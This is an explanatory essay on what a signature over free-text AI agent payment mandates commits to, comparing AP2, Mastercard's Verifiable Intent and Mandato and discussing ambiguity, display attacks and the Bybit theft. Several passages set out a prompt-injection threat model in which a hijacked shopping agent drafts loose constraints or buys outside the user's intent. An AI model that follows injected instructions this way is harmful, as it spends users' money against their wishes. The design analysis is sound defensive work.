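# Signing natural-language instructions to AI agents: what a signature over ambiguous text commits to

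## What an agent mandate is and what signing one involves

An agent mandate is a signed record of what a person, the signer, authorises an AI agent to do. The agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that can take actions such as searching shops, filling a cart, booking a seat and paying. A mandate can contain hard limits, purpose text or both. Hard limits are fields that ordinary code can check, such as a maximum amount, a list of payees or an expiry date. Purpose text is free text that states what the signer wants. A mandate with both is a hybrid mandate.

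Such a record is needed because online payment systems are built around a shopper looking at a merchant's page or a bank's app and pressing a button. The identity check, the permission to charge the card and the rules on who bears a loss all depend on that act, which doesn't happen when an agent pays while its user is asleep. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lists three resulting problems. Nobody can prove that the user authorized this particular purchase. The merchant cannot tell whether the request matches what the user wanted, or whether the agent misunderstood the user or invented product details. It is also unclear who pays when something goes wrong.

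The standard examples are small errands: buy these shoes when the price drops below 100 dollars, or buy two concert tickets near the stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than 1,000 dollars. In both, the agent is supposed to buy without asking the user at the moment of purchase, so the user has to approve earlier, before anyone knows the exact seats or price. An approval given that early has to be fairly general, and people mostly express general wishes in words.

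Besides the signer and the agent, there is a verifier, a party that checks the mandate before acting on it. This can be the merchant, the wallet provider that holds the user's card details, the merchant's payment processor or the card network. The verifier was not present when the user talked to the agent, and AP2's designers intend to keep those conversations private, so the mandate may be the only information the verifier has about what the user asked for.

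According to AP2's *Core Concepts*, the shopping agent drafts the mandate and the user signs it. The agent first restates the errand as it understood it. The user approves the restatement and confirms with a fingerprint or a similar check, and a key stored on the user's device then typically produces the signature. The agent writes the terms of its own authority, and the user adopts them by signing. In a later version of AP2, the user gives this approval on a trusted surface, which is a screen with no AI in it. The merchant receives a copy of the mandate and can show it to the card network, or whoever else decides, if there is a dispute.

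### The shoe mandate

The first version of AP2 includes a sample mandate short enough to use as an example throughout. Its fields appear below in plain words, with one addition.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Description | "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" |
| Merchants | empty |
| Product codes | empty |
| Refundable | required |
| Expiry | 16 September 2025, 15:00 UTC |
| User must confirm the final cart | no |
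| Maximum total | 200 dollars (**an addition**: the AP2 sample has no price field) |

The description is purpose text. Refundability, the expiry and the added maximum are hard limits. The original seems to omit a price deliberately. The blogger Chiao reproduces instructions for a shopping agent that fills in mandates like this one, and under them the agent must keep the user's guidance on price out of the mandate and use it only to filter recommendations. The maximum of 200 dollars is added here because a clear numerical limit will be useful later. It covers the whole charge, including tax and delivery. Code can't check even a numerical limit until it is clear what the limit covers, because a pair at 195 dollars with 12 dollars of tax is within a 200 dollar limit on the price but over a 200 dollar limit on the whole charge.

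AP2's sample continues with a merchant's offer for a single item, "Cool Shoes Max", at 120 dollars, with a date of 26 August 2025. The payment record adds a refund period of 30, presumably days. A few lines of code can check the hard limits by confirming that 120 is less than 200, that August comes before September, and that a refund is possible. The purpose text is harder to check because the offer gives no colour or size, and "cool" appears only in the product's name.

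### From text to signature

Suppose the signer's device now signs the whole record, description and limits together. The signer follows three steps, and the verifier repeats the first two before checking the signature.

Software usually stores a mandate as JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. Two programs can write the same record differently in JSON. They may put the expiry before or after the description, write 4.50 or 4.5, or add line breaks. These differences don't matter to a program that reads the fields, but a signature depends on the exact bytes, so the signer and the verifier both first convert the record to one agreed format, called its **canonical form**. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines a common way to do this. The program removes white space between elements, writes numbers in a fixed format, sorts the fields by name and encodes the result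 in UTF-8, the usual scheme for turning characters into bytes.

Canonical form leaves the text inside a field exactly as someone typed it, including capitals, punctuation and spaces. It even preserves differences that readers can't see. Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look the same on a screen. Software can convert both to the same form, which is called Unicode normalization, but Rundgren and colleagues require implementers to leave the text alone. Canonical form therefore standardizes the fields around the purpose text but hardly changes the purpose text itself.

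**Hashing.** A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from the canonical bytes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, accepts a message of almost any length and returns 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal digits. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US standards institute NIST, calls such a function secure if nobody can feasibly find a message that produces a given hash, or two different messages that produce the same one. Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible messages than 256-bit values, but no known method finds one in a practical amount of time. Claims about cryptographic security can become outdated, and Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have reported weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet, though not in NIST's newer post-quantum standards.

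A small change in the input to SHA-256 produces a very different hash. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop added to the sentence, it begins with ef537f25. The two hashes do not show that their inputs were nearly identical.

**Signing and checking.** The signer has a pair of keys, which are large numbers with a mathematical relation between them. The private key stays secret, and the signer uses it to produce signatures. Anyone may know the public key, which serves to check them. If *m* is the mandate, *C* the conversion to canonical form and *H* the hash function, then the signature *s* is

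*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*C*(*m*))).

The verifier receives a mandate *m′*, which may or may not be the one that the signer signed, together with *s*. It converts and hashes *m′* for itself and computes

Verify(public key, *H*(*C*(*m′*)), *s*),

which comes out as yes or no. In NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), this is the pattern for most of the approved methods. One of them, EdDSA, takes the message itself as input where the others take its hash, but the answer has the same significance.

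A successful signature check is of little use if the verifier does not know whose public key it used. As NIST points out, anyone can generate a working pair of keys, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, a signed statement from a trusted body that a public key belongs to a named owner.

Merchants' software already follows these steps. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026), which adds AP2's mandates to the Universal Commerce Protocol for online shops, has the merchant take its checkout record, with the goods, tax and total, set aside the part that will hold the signatures, and canonicalise and sign the rest. The platform acting for the user checks that signature before it shows the checkout to the user. The user's mandate then contains the complete checkout with the merchant's signature inside it. When the mandate comes back,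 the merchant can confirm that the signature is its own and that the totals still match. (UCP's documentation counts Unicode normalization among the differences that canonical form absorbs. On that point it is wrong, and an implementer who relied on it would see some signatures fail.)

Changing even one character of the shoe mandate after signing makes the check fail, because the verifier's hash no longer corresponds to the signature. This happens if somebody raises the maximum from 200 to 900, but also if somebody changes "red" to "Red", which alters a single byte from 72 to 52 in hexadecimal and leaves the meaning the same. A word processor can also invalidate the signature by replacing the straight apostrophe in "I'd", which takes one byte, with a curly one, which takes three. The failed check doesn't show which character changed or whether the change mattered.

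### What the words leave open

Even if nobody has altered the mandate and the check succeeds, the agent still has to choose a pair of shoes, and the nine signed words leave it a lot of discretion. They do so in four ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

A phrase is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. People who work with colour call a red with some blue in it a cool red, so "cool red shoes" can mean shoes in that shade or red shoes that are stylish. A stylish pair in tomato red fits only the second meaning. Asking the signer one short question would clear this up, because there are only a few possible answers.

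The instruction is still vague if the signer answers that they meant stylish shoes in any shade of red. "Red" now has one meaning but no sharp boundary, so burgundy, coral, or a white trainer with a red sole may or may not count. "Cool" is vaguer because its boundary also depends on the taste of whoever is judging. Code can check a range of colour codes in place of "red", but somebody has to decide where that range stops, because the word doesn't specify it.

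The meaning of an instruction can depend on context. "My size" is clear to anyone who knows who is speaking and what size they wear, but neither fact is in the mandate. The agent has to look them up, perhaps in a customer profile or past orders, and perhaps convert a European size into an American one. If the last order was a present for a daughter, the agent may well buy shoes in the daughter's size. The facts can also change between signing and purchase, for instance if somebody edits the profile, while the signed text stays the same.

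The mandate doesn't specify a brand, delivery date or number of pairs, and its fields for merchants and product codes are empty. Most English speakers would take "some shoes" to mean one pair, but three pairs at 60 dollars each would also stay within the 200-dollar limit. A signer may leave out a detail because they have no preference or because the answer seemed too obvious to write down, and the signed bytes are identical in both cases.

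These categories overlap somewhat. "Cool" appears under two of them, and the uncertainty about the number of pairs arguably comes either from the text's silence or from the word "some". In every case, someone or something has to supply what the text lacks. The interpreter is whoever or whatever does this, whether a model, a person or a court, and a reading is the set of actions that the interpreter takes the purpose text to allow. A strict interpreter's reading of the shoe mandate might let the agent choose from only a dozen pairs in a large shop, while a generous interpreter's might let it choose from several hundred.

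Someone other than the signer's own agent may interpret the instructions. In AP2's concert example, the user asks for two tickets as close to the main stage as possible, within a budget of 1,000 dollars, and the merchant finds three seating options that fit. The protocol lets the merchant either call the user back to choose or sell the cheapest tickets that meet the criteria. A merchant that sells the cheapest tickets without asking has interpreted the user's words, and it has a financial stake in the result.

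This raises three questions for the signer and everyone who relies on the signature. Does the signature fix the meaning of the words, or only their bytes? If the meaning can change, what can change it: a newer model, another company's agent, or a web page the agent happened to read just before choosing? And which part of the mandate takes precedence when the only cool red shoes in the signer's size cost 210 dollars, or when the limits permit something the words seem to rule out?

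## How current protocols treat signed free text

A signature covers every field of a mandate in the same way, but the parties who receive the mandate use those fields differently. Free text is a **constraint** if the verifier must apply it before allowing a purchase. It is **evidence** if nobody has to apply it at the time of purchase but somebody can consult it in a later dispute. It is a **label** if nothing depends on it.

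Text in a mandate is a constraint if changing it can change the verifier's decision about a proposed purchase. The test is to replace the text with something quite different and have the signer sign again, so that the signature check still succeeds. In the shoe mandate, replacing the nine words with "I'd like a garden hose" doesn't affect code that compares a price and a date, so the words aren't a constraint for that code. Whether they are evidence or a label depends on the rules for disputes, which usually come from a card network rather than the protocol. A constraint can also be evidence, as when a merchant refuses carts above 200 dollars and later shows the same limit to the network.

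### The agent's summary in AP2 0.1

Free text is most prominent in the first version of AP2, which Google announced in September 2025. In that version, a user who is present at the purchase signs a Cart Mandate with the exact goods and price, while a user who will be away signs an Intent Mandate. An Intent Mandate may contain the identities of the payer and payee, the payment methods the agent may charge, data for fraud checks, shopping criteria such as product categories or refundability, an expiry time, and a field called "Prompt Playback".

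The Prompt Playback is the agent's restatement of the user's request, which may or may not use the user's own words. If a user types "need something red and fun for my sister's wedding, no heels", the agent might write "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". This leaves out the wedding and the condition against heels, and because it is in the first person, a later reader will probably think the user wrote it.

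AP2's Prompt Playback field fits awkwardly with one of the protocol's own principles, that trust cannot rest only on interpreting the ambiguous output of a language model, because the playback is such an output. Signing it adds a person's approval, which has some value if the person read the sentence carefully, but doesn't make the sentence less ambiguous.

As in the concert example, the merchant decides whether the signed text is clear enough or the user has to come back. AP2 lets merchants weigh lost sales against returns and unhappy customers in deciding this. It has no rule requiring a merchant to refuse a product that fits the text badly, and no procedure for comparing the product with the text. Merchants may therefore take the text into account, but it does not constrain them.

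In a dispute, the signed text is evidence. AP2 includes a table of likely disputes and the records that would help settle each. One is a "mispick", where the agent buys something that violates the mandate because it costs too much or is the wrong item. Comparing the mandate with the cart should show the discrepancy. This works if the text specifies red shoes and the cart contains blue ones, but if the cart contains burgundy loafers, the person deciding the dispute has the right documents and still has to interpret them. The table is only a guide, since each payment network sets its own liability rules.

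Sending the text to the merchant can also reveal how much the user is willing to pay. In one of AP2's future scenarios, a user wants a jacket in a colour that is out of stock and tells the agent they would pay up to 20% more for it. The agent puts this in a signed Intent Mandate, and the merchant's agent responds with a higher-priced offer. The user may get the jacket, but a seller who knows that a customer will accept 20% more has little reason to ask for only 10% more.

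Version 0.1 supported only purchases with the user present and left purchases in the user's absence to later versions, so the Intent Mandate was partly a plan. Others built on the format anyway. In a demonstration by Proof, an identity verification company, a user authorises an agent to buy a tent. The mandate contains a category ("camping-gear"), a merchant, a limit of 500 dollars and a prompt summary: "Find me a 4-season backpacking tent from Summit Co under $500". The words "4-season backpacking tent" appear only in the summary, so a 480-dollar camping stove from the same shop would satisfy all the structured fields. The two price limits also differ slightly, because a tent at exactly 500 dollars meets the maximum in the structured field but is not "under $500".

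### Product IDs in AP2 0.2

Version 0.2, from April 2026, drops the Intent Mandate. A Checkout Mandate now covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Either can be open or closed. The user signs an open mandate before anyone knows the exact transaction. It contains constraints and the agent's public key. Once the agent finds a suitable purchase, it fills in the details, signs the resulting closed mandate with its own key, and presents the open and closed mandates to the verifier.

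The rules for constraints leave little room for free text. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires validation to happen in deterministic code (code that always gives the same result for the same input), even where a merchant otherwise uses an AI agent. Anyone who defines a new type of constraint must give it a unique name, a schema for its fields and an evaluation algorithm. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a verifier must treat any constraint it does not recognise as failed. It then returns an error, and the parties can ask the user instead.

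AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* justifies this strictness by assuming that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, an attack in which text on a web page or in a message gets a model to follow the attacker's instructions. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. A 200-dollar limit checked by ordinary code will hold even if an attacker controls the shopping agent, but a merchant's model that judges whether a product fits "cool red shoes" is itself vulnerable to prompt injection.

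No constraint in version 0.2 can hold the words "cool red shoes". A developer could define one, with an algorithm that searches the product description for "red", but every merchant who had not adopted the extension would have to reject the mandate. The developer could instead define a type of mandate with an ordinary text field, but a verifier would only check that the agent had copied the text unchanged into the closed mandate. The agent therefore has to translate the words into other fields before the user signs.

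| Shoe mandate | Counterpart in version 0.2 |
|---|---|
| "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" | A list of acceptable products, each with an ID and a title, and a quantity |
| Merchants: empty | No merchant constraint at all (an empty list of allowed merchants fails the check) |
| Refundable: required | None of the predefined constraints covers refunds |
| Expiry: 16 September 2025 | An expiry field |
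| User must confirm the final cart: no | The user signs open mandates, and the agent signs the closed ones |
| Maximum total: 200 dollars | An amount range in the Payment Mandate, with a maximum of 20,000 cents |

The translation settles some questions, such as whether "some shoes" means one pair or three, because the quantity field is required. But it has no field for the requirement that the shoes be refundable, which was a hard limit in the original. In AP2's sample checkout, the return policy is text from the merchant, "30-day returns", and no constraint refers to it.

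The most important change is in the first row. The agent searches the shops, decides which shoes are cool, red and the right size, and lists their IDs. How the agent works out what the user wants is outside AP2's scope. Someone still has to interpret "cool", but the agent now does so before the user signs, so the user signs what we earlier called a reading. This makes verification easy, because a merchant can check the list without seeing the user's original words.

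The AP2 documentation illustrates the check with a shopper who wants shoes and socks. The shoes may be item BAB1234, "Red Style", or item FAF1234, "Blue Style", and the socks must be item QRT1234, "The Best Socks". A cart passes if it contains the socks and one of the two pairs of shoes, but a cart with both pairs, or with shoes and no socks, is invalid.

Every item on the list must have an ID and a title, and the signature covers both, but the matching rule uses only the ID. If the agent had switched the titles, so that the user approved BAB1234 as "Blue Style", the same carts would pass. In AP2's longer example, the user approves "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", while the merchant's checkout calls the product "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold — Women's 9". The purchase goes through because the IDs match. The approved title does not mention a size, but the ID ends in "womens_9_0", where few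 shoppers would look for it.

The title is a label at the time of purchase, but it could become evidence later, since a signer who approved "Red Style" and received blue shoes would point to it. AP2 allows the parties to use both mandates as evidence of what the user saw, but leaves the details of dispute resolution out of its scope, including whether the title or the ID should count when they conflict. A signer who can't see what the ID refers to depends on the trusted surface to show the right product, which the next section discusses.

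### What structure gains and loses

The preference for structured permissions is older than AP2. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) proposed extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "log in with" buttons, with credentials for AI agents. People would express permissions in natural language, and software would translate these into access-control settings that others can audit and that the party at the other end can enforce without interpreting anything.

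Two merchants who check the same list against the same cart should reach the same answer, and a court can repeat the check years later. Neither merchant needs to run a language model or trust someone else's. A product list is also more private than prose. In AP2 0.2, the agent reveals only the entries a verifier needs, so a merchant selling one pair of shoes learns that this pair was acceptable but not which others were.

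The losses are harder to see because they happen before anything reaches the verifier. A list can't include shoes that a shop starts selling tomorrow, even if they are exactly what the signer had in mind. Lists are also poorly suited to requests for the best of something. AP2's documentation for version 0.2 still includes the task of buying concert tickets close to the main stage, and the budget for it translates easily into an amount range. "Close to the main stage" could become a list of seats if the agent knows the seat IDs before the tickets go on sale. "As close as possible", the wording in version 0.1, requires comparing the chosen seats with all the others on offer, which can't be done by checking one cart against a fixed list.

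The signed record also no longer shows why a product is on the list. Suppose the signer meant "cool" as a shade, but the agent took it to mean stylish and included a tomato-red pair among twelve acceptable pairs. In version 0.1, the signer could show the sentence and argue about its meaning. Version 0.2 leaves the sentence out of the mandate, and the signed list is evidence that the signer accepted tomato red. The structured format shifts more of the risk of a misreading to the signer, who is supposed to catch it on the approval screen.

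How serious this is depends mostly on whether people can check the list. Twelve pairs with photographs are probably easier to judge than a sentence about coolness, because the signer can see each pair and strike out the wrong ones. Most people will approve a list of several hundred entries unread. An agent may also avoid the problem by leaving the list out, since AP2 makes constraints optional. It can propose a mandate that limits only the merchant and the amount, which lets it buy anything in the shop for up to 200 dollars. The code will enforce those two limits, but it won't check that the purchase is a pair of shoes.

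The approval screen matters even more because AP2's designers assume that an attacker may control the agent. This could happen while the agent drafts the list as well as while it shops. AP2 relies on constraints to limit the damage in either case, but constraints that a compromised agent wrote are only as good as the signer's review of them.

### Text that remains in the Payment Mandate

AP2's *Payment Mandate* has no field for a purpose or a prompt. It does have some free text in the merchant's name, the names of a payment service, and a description of the payment method, such as a card network and the last four digits. The specification calls this description informational, so it is meant as a label. An optional field holds risk data, an open-ended collection of signals that the trusted surface gathers when the user signs. The specification does not fix the contents of this field, so it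 could also include text.

The merchant's name is a less clear case. A signer can restrict payment to a list of allowed payees, but the rule says only that the payee must be "present" in the list, without specifying whether the IDs or the whole records must match. In the specification's example, the allowed payee has a name and a website but no ID, although the definition of a merchant requires one. A program that compares IDs would ignore the name and, in this example, have no ID to compare. A program that compares whole records would treat the name as a constraint and reject a shop that has since added "Ltd" to its name.

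Even the amounts need some interpretation. AP2 requires the maximum in an amount range to be a whole number of cents, yet its example for a payment in US dollars gives a maximum of 100.50. A program that enforces the rule would reject this figure, and one that read it as cents would allow barely more than a dollar. The constraint for a total budget accepts any number and does not specify a unit, so the 1000.00 in its example could mean 1,000 dollars or 10, though the lower figure is clearly implausible. A later draft can correct both errors with a line of text, but a similar correction for "cool" would have to settle a matter of taste.

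### Descriptions and purposes beside enforced limits

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a draft specification first made public in March 2026, keeps the free-text descriptions but limits what they can do. It defines a chain of three signed records. The payment card's provider signs a record identifying the user's key. The user signs a second record that sets constraints and names the agent's key. The agent signs the third in two parts, one with the payment details for the card network and one with the checkout details for the merchant. Each signer vouches for the key that signs the next record, so a verifier can trace a purchase back to the user.

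Under Mastercard's scheme, software verifies the amount, payee and merchant when the agent buys. Product name, brand, colour and size are descriptive fields, which "provide informational context". In the shoe mandate, colour and size are most of what the signer asked for. The agent could record them as "colour: red" and "size: 9", and a pair of blue shoes in size 6 would still pass the checks. Putting words into separate fields makes them easier for a program to read, but they constrain the purchase only if a rule requires someone to compare them with the product.

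The overview also lists allowed line items among the constraints that the signature covers, so a signer can presumably restrict the agent to particular products, much as in AP2. This would matter for the overview's example of a delegated purchase, "a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". If the signature constrained only the amount and the merchant, an agent that spent $290 on balls and bought no racket would be within its authority. When the agent shops alone, the user's record can last from 24 hours to 30 days, and a product list may well be out of date by the end.

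Mastercard, which introduced the format with Google, describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised, and argues that everyone needs facts instead of guesswork when something goes wrong. The descriptive fields can help provide those facts. If a user signed "colour: red" and received blue shoes, the signed field would be useful evidence. However, the specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope, so how much that evidence counts again depends on the card network.

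The separation is sharper in *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a design from outside the payments industry. *Mandato* describes a program that sits between an AI agent and its tools and checks every request against a signed mandate. The mandate lists the tools the agent may use and, for each one, sets conditions on the inputs, an optional quota, and whether a person must confirm the request. The language for writing conditions is deliberately small. A condition can require that a value equal another, belong to a fixed set, lie within a numerical range, begin with certain characters (for identifiers only), or be present or absent. Racioppi wants every decision to be explainable in one line per condition.

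The program decides without a language model whether to permit a request, send it to a person or deny it. It denies requests by default, so an unknown tool, an expired mandate or a condition outside the small language leads to a refusal.

A Mandato mandate also contains a declared purpose, which the program copies into every log record. Racioppi includes it to help organisations show that they used personal data only for the stated purpose, as European data protection law requires. Formally, the purpose is one of the contextual conditions that a request must meet, alongside time windows and the identity of the session. But while a time window has an obvious test, Racioppi describes no test that compares a request with the purpose. If an agent's stated purpose is to buy cool red shoes and it has permission to spend up to 200 dollars, it can buy a blender for 150 dollars. Mandato will permit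 the purchase and log it alongside the stated purpose.

The purpose text in Mandato is therefore relatively strong evidence. Each log record includes a hash of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old entry has to recompute all the later ones, and regular timestamps from an outside service would expose the change. When one agent passes work to another, the second mandate must retain all the conditions of the first, which on a plain reading includes the purpose. An auditor could search the log for blenders, but only after the money has gone. Racioppi acknowledges that the system does not defend against misuse that satisfies every condition, because its constraints "bound *authority*, not *judgment*".

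Racioppi plans to test how much of what people want to authorise fits into such a small language, by measuring the share of needs in pilot organisations that it can express without workarounds and cataloguing those it can't. The system is still under construction and there are no results yet. The share will probably vary a great deal by task, since paying invoices from known suppliers mostly involves names and amounts, while choosing a present depends mostly on taste.

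### Where the standards stand in late 2026

None of these designs is a finished standard. AP2 is at version 0.2, and Google has handed the specification to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Two FIDO technical working groups, one for agent authentication and one for payments, are continuing the work, while the sample code stays in AP2's public repository. In September 2026 FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, was still calling for common rules in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He argued that agentic commerce needs human authorisation and limits that others can verify cryptographically, and limits are the part of a mandate that the existing drafts handle best.

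The card industry is developing a parallel framework through EMVCo, the technical body that manages the specifications for chip cards and related payment technology. EMVCo released a draft framework for agent payments on 1 September 2026 and took comments until the end of that month. The framework's central idea, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, is a set of shared "Intent Services" that payment companies could use to register, retrieve and manage a consumer's intent before, during and after a transaction. No company has to adopt the framework yet.

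A shared service of this kind would help with limits that span several purchases. In PYMNTS's example, a consumer allows an agent to spend 300 dollars a month on groceries. Each purchase may look fine to the shop that handles it, and only someone who can see the running total will notice when one exceeds the limit. Checking this limit takes only arithmetic. PYMNTS also expects that disputes may require a fuller record of what the consumer told the agent, which would presumably include words. PYMNTS's later article *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) again describes the aim as giving payment companies access to information about what the consumer authorised. A bank that could read the consumer's sentence would still need a rule for applying it.

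The companies are also trying to connect their separate systems. McConvey (2026), in *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*, reports that FIDO, Visa, Mastercard and EMVCo are working on trusted identity and payment frameworks for agents. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026), published a week later, covers an effort to let agent payments work across protocols.

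Free text is likely to cause trouble when a mandate is converted between formats, because its role can change. Suppose a program converts a Mastercard mandate for shoes, with the descriptive field "colour: red", into AP2's format. If it turns the colour into a new type of constraint, merchants who don't recognise the type must refuse the purchase. If it leaves the colour out, the converted mandate no longer contains that evidence. If it puts "red" in a product title, the word is still signed but doesn't restrict which shoes the agent may buy. The converted mandate also needs a new signature because its bytes have changed, and whoever signs it has to decide which of these versions the user agreed to.

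## What a valid signature proves about the signer

A successful signature check on the shoe mandate directly supports only the claim that the signer's key signed these bytes. To conclude that the signer agreed to what the mandate says, one must also assume that the signer saw the words "cool red shoes", approved them as an instruction to buy, and meant by "cool" what the agent took it to mean.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can go wrong while the signature stays valid |
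|---|---|---|
| This key signed these bytes | The signature check, plus something that links the key to a person | Somebody other than the signer used the key |
| The signer saw this text | A record of what the screen showed, and a reason to trust the screen | The screen showed something else, or nobody read it |
| The signer approved it for this purpose | A signed statement of purpose, or the circumstances of signing | The signer thought they were logging in or acknowledging a draft |
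| The signer meant this by it | Earlier messages, past purchases, the signer's own explanation | The signer and the agent understood the same words differently |

### Who used the key

A signature traditionally certifies only that the sender of a message knew the key (Gabbay, 2026, *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*). A certificate can name the key's owner, but the sender may have been somebody else. In a mailing-list discussion about signing web data, one participant suggested that signing the human-readable text would at least make clear what people had signed. Sporny (2021) disagreed, because signers can always say that someone tricked them, the screen showed something different, a virus clicked the button, or a roommate had taken their phone. Witnesses and notaries exist partly to rule out such explanations.

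Better hardware can make it less likely that someone else, such as a roommate, produced the signature. A passkey is a key pair that replaces a password, and the device holding it can require a fingerprint or a PIN before it signs. The signed data includes one flag for whether a person was present and another for whether the device verified who it was. However, a signer could still give a genuine fingerprint after a virus had changed the text on the screen.

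AP2 defines two arrangements for approving mandates. In one, the signing key belongs to the agent's provider rather than the user. The provider shows the mandate on its own trusted surface, obtains the user's consent, and then signs. A successful check shows that the provider's key signed the mandate, but the merchant has to trust the provider for everything about the user. In the other arrangement, the user holds a credential from an outside issuer, such as a digital payment card, and the merchant relies on that issuer to guarantee that the trusted surface asked for consent properly.

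### What you see is what you sign

Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of the security company Cryptomathic coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, it means being able to demonstrate that what the signer reads on the screen is authentic, and that they can sign only if nobody has tampered with it.

Taken literally, "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) is impossible. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that a signer never sees the bits that the device signs, only one of their possible representations. The signer's computer sends the document both to the device that signs it and to the software and screen that display it as words. The system has to ensure that the same bytes reach both, and that the displayed result means the same thing to whoever opens the document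 later, perhaps on a different machine.

Lioy and colleagues write this second condition as

*F*ₛ(*doc*) ≡ *F*ᵥ(*doc*),

where *F*ₛ stands for everything the signer's system does to display the document, *F*ᵥ for everything the verifier's system does, and ≡ for having the same meaning. The condition must hold for any verifier, at any time after signing and on any computer. The two displays needn't look identical. An order that arrives by fax is still the same order if the print is worse but complete and readable.

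The condition fails when the same bytes look different on two screens. In *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures*, Alsaid and Mitchell discuss documents containing small programs, such as word-processor macros, that can change the displayed text after signing without changing the file. They also cite 2002 work by Jøsang and colleagues showing that replacing a font can give one document different meanings on different computers.

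This can happen without an attacker. FSFLA's *Signing digital documents* (2024) describes an unclear part of the PDF format that affects the size of some text. Most viewers show the text normally, but some printers shrink it to a thousandth of its intended size. Someone who prints a contract, reads the paper copy and then signs the file could commit to a paragraph that was invisible on paper.

Different bytes can also look the same, as with the two encodings of "é". A Cyrillic "а" is indistinguishable from a Latin "a" in most fonts, so a list of allowed merchants could include a web address that the signer mistakes for their usual shop's. Invisible control characters used with right-to-left scripts can also change the order in which software displays letters. A page on the website of the text editor Yudit warns that this could mislead a signer about a document's wording.

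Alsaid and Mitchell review several remedies. The signer's software can refuse any format that allows dynamic content, or it can convert the document to an image and sign that. An image looks much the same everywhere, but it takes more bandwidth, and a merchant's code can't easily extract a 200-dollar limit from it. Malicious software could also swap the document between viewing and signing, which is an argument for having one program do both.

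Mandates avoid some of these problems because JSON is plain data and contains no macros. But few shoppers would want to approve raw JSON, so software has to turn the fields into a readable page, and that page can differ from the fields. Even a perfect display doesn't resolve the ambiguity of "cool", because two people can understand the same word differently.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, attackers stole about 1.5 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by getting its own signers to approve the transaction. The Edge Malaysia's *FBI says North Korea was responsible for US$1.5b cryptocurrency exchange ByBit hack* (2025) attributes the dollar figure to the FBI, which held North Korea responsible. Al-Monitor's *North Korea behind $1.5 billion crypto theft, FBI says* (2025) gives Bybit's figure of 400,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. That much ether was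 worth about 1.1 billion dollars at that day's price, and most of the difference was in tokens that represent ether on deposit.

The money was in a cold wallet, which keeps its keys offline. According to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, at least three people had to approve any transfer. They used a web page run by Safe, the company whose software managed the approvals, to review what looked like a routine transfer to a wallet in more regular use. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that the forensic firm Sygnia found the attackers had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer and planted code aimed specifically at Bybit's signers. The page displayed the expected transfer but sent different data to the signers' hardware wallets, the small devices that hold the keys. The signers signed that data, which gave the attackers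 control of the cold wallet.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. CertiK's *Bybit incident technical analysis* reports that he later said the destination address looked correct and the page really was Safe's, but that he hadn't checked the data on the hardware wallet's own screen. Checking might have been hard, because such devices often show technical data or a hash that few people can interpret. Approving a transaction without being able to interpret what the device shows is known as blind signing.

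Requiring three signatures protects against one dishonest or careless signer, but here all the signers seem to have relied on the same web page, so altering that page was enough to mislead them. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers use a second source of information by calculating the transaction's hash on a separate secure computer and comparing it, byte by byte, with the hash on the hardware wallet.

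The signatures in the Bybit theft were valid, and the Ethereum network was right to accept them as signatures. *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (Schneier, 2025) quotes Bybit's statement that the attack "masked the signing interface". The signers approved the transfer shown on the screen, which was not the one they signed.

Trail of Bits' remedy works because the signers knew exactly which transaction they intended and could calculate its hash themselves. Someone who asks an agent for shoes has no independent version to compare against, because the agent drafts the mandate. A second computer could confirm that the bytes match the draft, but not that the draft matches the request.

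### Approval screens for agents

AP2's documentation gives an example of the message an agent sends to ask a user to approve a $150 purchase. The message contains two separate objects. The first supplies text for the confirmation screen: the merchant's name, the amount "USD 150.00", and a table whose single row reads "Adult Holland Lop Rabbit". The second contains the mandates, which list the amount as 15,000 cents and include the payee, the card, and the merchant's signed checkout, encoded.

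Only the screen text mentions the rabbit in readable form. In the mandates, the item for sale is inside the encoded checkout, which a person can't read without decoding it. If the wallet displayed the screen text and never decoded the checkout, the user would see a rabbit whatever the checkout contained. AP2 requires the trusted surface to show the user the mandate's content, so a careful implementation would decode the checkout and compare it with the screen text. AP2's example, which is only an illustration, doesn't include that step.

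Each object in the example also names a hash function, so the signed response can include a hash of the screen text as well as the mandates. In a dispute, anyone who had kept the text could then show that the wallet received it, although they would still have to trust that the wallet displayed it and the user read it.

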